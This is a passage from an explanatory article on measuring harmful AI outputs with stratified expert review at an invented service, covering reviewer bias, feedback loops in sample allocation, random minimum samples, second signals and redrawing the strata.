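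Those conditions were favourable. For three of the four collections, the researchers had created the blind spots themselves by removing whole groups from the training data. They could also check 20% of the items they were searching, compared with 0.2% at the invented service. The method also can't find a pattern that the available features don't capture.

### Reviewers who know the stratum

Information about where an output came from can change an expert's verdict on it. Sabadin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sap and colleagues (2019) told some annotators the likely dialect of a tweet. Those annotators were significantly less likely than the others to call the same tweet offensive. A "high risk" label could plausibly have the opposite effect, though the experiment didn't test that.

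Suppose reviewers at the invented service can see which stratum each output comes from. They become suspicious in the high-risk stratum and wrongly fail 2% of the harmless outputs, and they skim in the low-risk stratum and miss half the failures. The estimated prevalence would average 0.329%, almost correct because the two errors nearly cancel. But the high-risk stratum would appear to hold 66% of all failures instead of 60%, and the low-risk stratum 7% instead of 13%. The classifier would look better than it is, and the team might respond by reading fewer low-risk outputs.

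### When labels choose the next sample

Experts' verdicts often determine which outputs they review next. If the team uses the failures it has found to set quotas or train its classifier, an early imbalance in sampling can grow.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this in software that sends police where past records predict crime. Officers can record only the crimes they come across, so each patrol adds records for the area they visited. The researchers modelled two neighbourhoods as red and black balls in an urn:

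1. Draw a ball at random, and send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. If the officer finds a crime, put the ball back with another of the same colour. Otherwise just put it back.
3. Repeat the next day.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If one has a rate of 10% and the other 11%, the second should get 52% of the patrols, but in the model it is certain to get all of them eventually.

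They then ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, dividing patrols between the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

The remedy was to discard some records. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the system ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find there. Ensign and colleagues note that this is a variant of the Horvitz-Thompson method. With the correction, the simulated urns settled near the right split. They also tried it on PredPol, a commercial policing system, whose predictions had varied wildly between runs but now moved around the right value, though they were still noisy. The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. That is doubtful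 for police, and equally doubtful for reviewers who know which stratum an output came from.

The invented service would have the same problem if it divided each week's reviews in proportion to the failures found the week before. The table shows the average results for the high-, medium- and low-risk strata:

| Week | Quotas from raw counts | Quotas from weighted counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 / 541 / 1,217 | 242 / 541 / 1,217 |
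| 2 | 1,779 / 199 / 22 | 1,194 / 537 / 269 |
| 3 | 1,989 / 11 / 0 | 1,194 / 537 / 269 |

With raw counts, the low-risk stratum has no reviews by the third week, whereas with weighted counts the quotas stop changing after one update. The weighted quotas aren't good for measuring prevalence, and a week with no failures in the low-risk stratum would still reduce its quota to zero unless the team set a minimum.

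Retraining the classifier can produce a slower version of the same loop. The hidden kind accounts for 9% of all failures but less than 1% of those the experts label. If the team also uses unread low-risk outputs as examples of safe behaviour, it will mislabel nearly all 300 of the week's hidden failures as safe. Weighting the training examples would restore the hidden kind to its proper share on average, but in two weeks out of three there would be no labelled example of it to weight.

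### What do the remedies cost?

#### A random minimum in every stratum

Reviewing a fixed number of randomly chosen outputs from the low-risk stratum helps keep the estimate unbiased. In *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) used this design to test AI-assisted screening for curvature of the spine. Of 5,026 schoolchildren, 185 screened positive, and X-rays confirmed 160 cases. The researchers also X-rayed a random 300 of the 4,841 who had screened negative and found two more cases.

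The screening caught 160 of 162 cases, an unweighted sensitivity of 98.8%. But each of the two missed cases represented 16 children, so the weighted sensitivity was 83.2%. Based on exact 95% confidence limits for two cases in 300, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 58% to 98%. Even so, without the 300 X-rays the study would have had no evidence of any missed cases.

When a safety team moves reviews from the high-risk stratum to the low-risk one, the main drawback is that it catches fewer failures, about one fewer for every five reviews moved. A minimum of 300 low-risk reviews a week catches about 60 fewer failures and gives a 10% weekly chance of seeing the hidden kind. Neyman allocation's 1,217 catches about 243 fewer and gives a 33% chance. A 95% chance in one week would take about 9,000 low-risk reviews, more than four times the whole budget. Random reviews are therefore a slow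 way to discover what the classifier misses, though they are essential for measuring it.

#### A second signal

A team can find hidden failures faster by subdividing the low-risk stratum using information that the risk score doesn't contain. This information might come from user complaints, clusters of similar conversations, or a judge trained on different data. Suppose the team uses such information to pick out 9,000 low-risk outputs that include half of the 300 hidden failures, and moves 100 of its 1,217 low-risk reviews to those outputs. The chance of seeing at least one of the hidden failures in a week rises from 33% to 84%, and the standard error of the prevalence estimate falls from 0.074 to 0.068 percentage points.

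If the signal is useless, the chance stays at 33% and the standard error rises only to 0.075, so adding it risks little beyond the computation it needs. However, a second signal may miss the same cases as the first. For example, two classifiers trained mostly on English may both fail in Arabic. Sabadin and colleagues suggest looking for harmful behaviour, such as a request for secrecy or a demand for money, because it should vary less between languages than harmful words do. They have not tested this idea, since suitable test sets don't yet exist.

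Some differences between groups will also arise by chance. Sabadin and colleagues show that the measured gap between the best- and worst-served languages tends to be larger than the true gap, even when a system serves all of them equally well. With many small strata, at least one will usually look alarming by chance.

#### An open label for other harms

Adding "other harm" to the review form lets an expert fail an output that fits no category. The label is easy to add, but it helps only with outputs that experts read, and its vagueness makes mistakes more likely. If it led reviewers to fail one more harmless low-risk output in 1,000, the estimate would gain about 900 false failures a week, three times the number of hidden failures that the label was meant to reveal.

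A second expert should check every output marked "other harm", and the team should report these cases separately at first. Once a pattern is clear enough to have its own category, reviewers can recheck older samples under the new definition so that the published rate doesn't jump when the category is introduced.

#### Hiding the stratum

Mixing all the outputs into one queue and removing their scores is easy when everyone reviews the same kinds of output. It is harder when a biologist and a suicide-prevention specialist need separate queues, but each queue can still mix risk levels. Some reviewers want a warning before they read distressing material, and that warning may reveal some of the information the team wants to hide.

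Reviewers still need to see the context when the score is hidden. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat. It could come from a stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present, and a reviewer can't judge it without knowing which.

The team could check whether scores influence its experts by showing the scores for a random half of the outputs. With 242 high-risk reviews a week, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the team could detect only a very large effect in one week. Ten weeks of reviews would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points.

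#### Redrawing the strata

After experts discover a new kind of failure, the team can train the classifier to recognise it and then redraw the strata. Suppose the new classifier moves 1,000 outputs, including 200 of the 300 hidden failures, from the low-risk stratum to the high-risk one. With the same quotas, experts would see about 4.5 failures of this kind a week instead of 0.4.

The overall estimate stays comparable from week to week if the weights match each week's strata, but the failure rate of the "high-risk stratum" doesn't, because each redraw changes which outputs that stratum contains. Each redraw also takes time for retraining and checks.

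Redrawing the strata on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, is safer than redrawing them whenever the experts find something, which would adapt the strata mainly to harms the current design already catches. At each redraw, the team can look for languages and products with few recent reviews and compare the sampling frame with an independent count of outputs.
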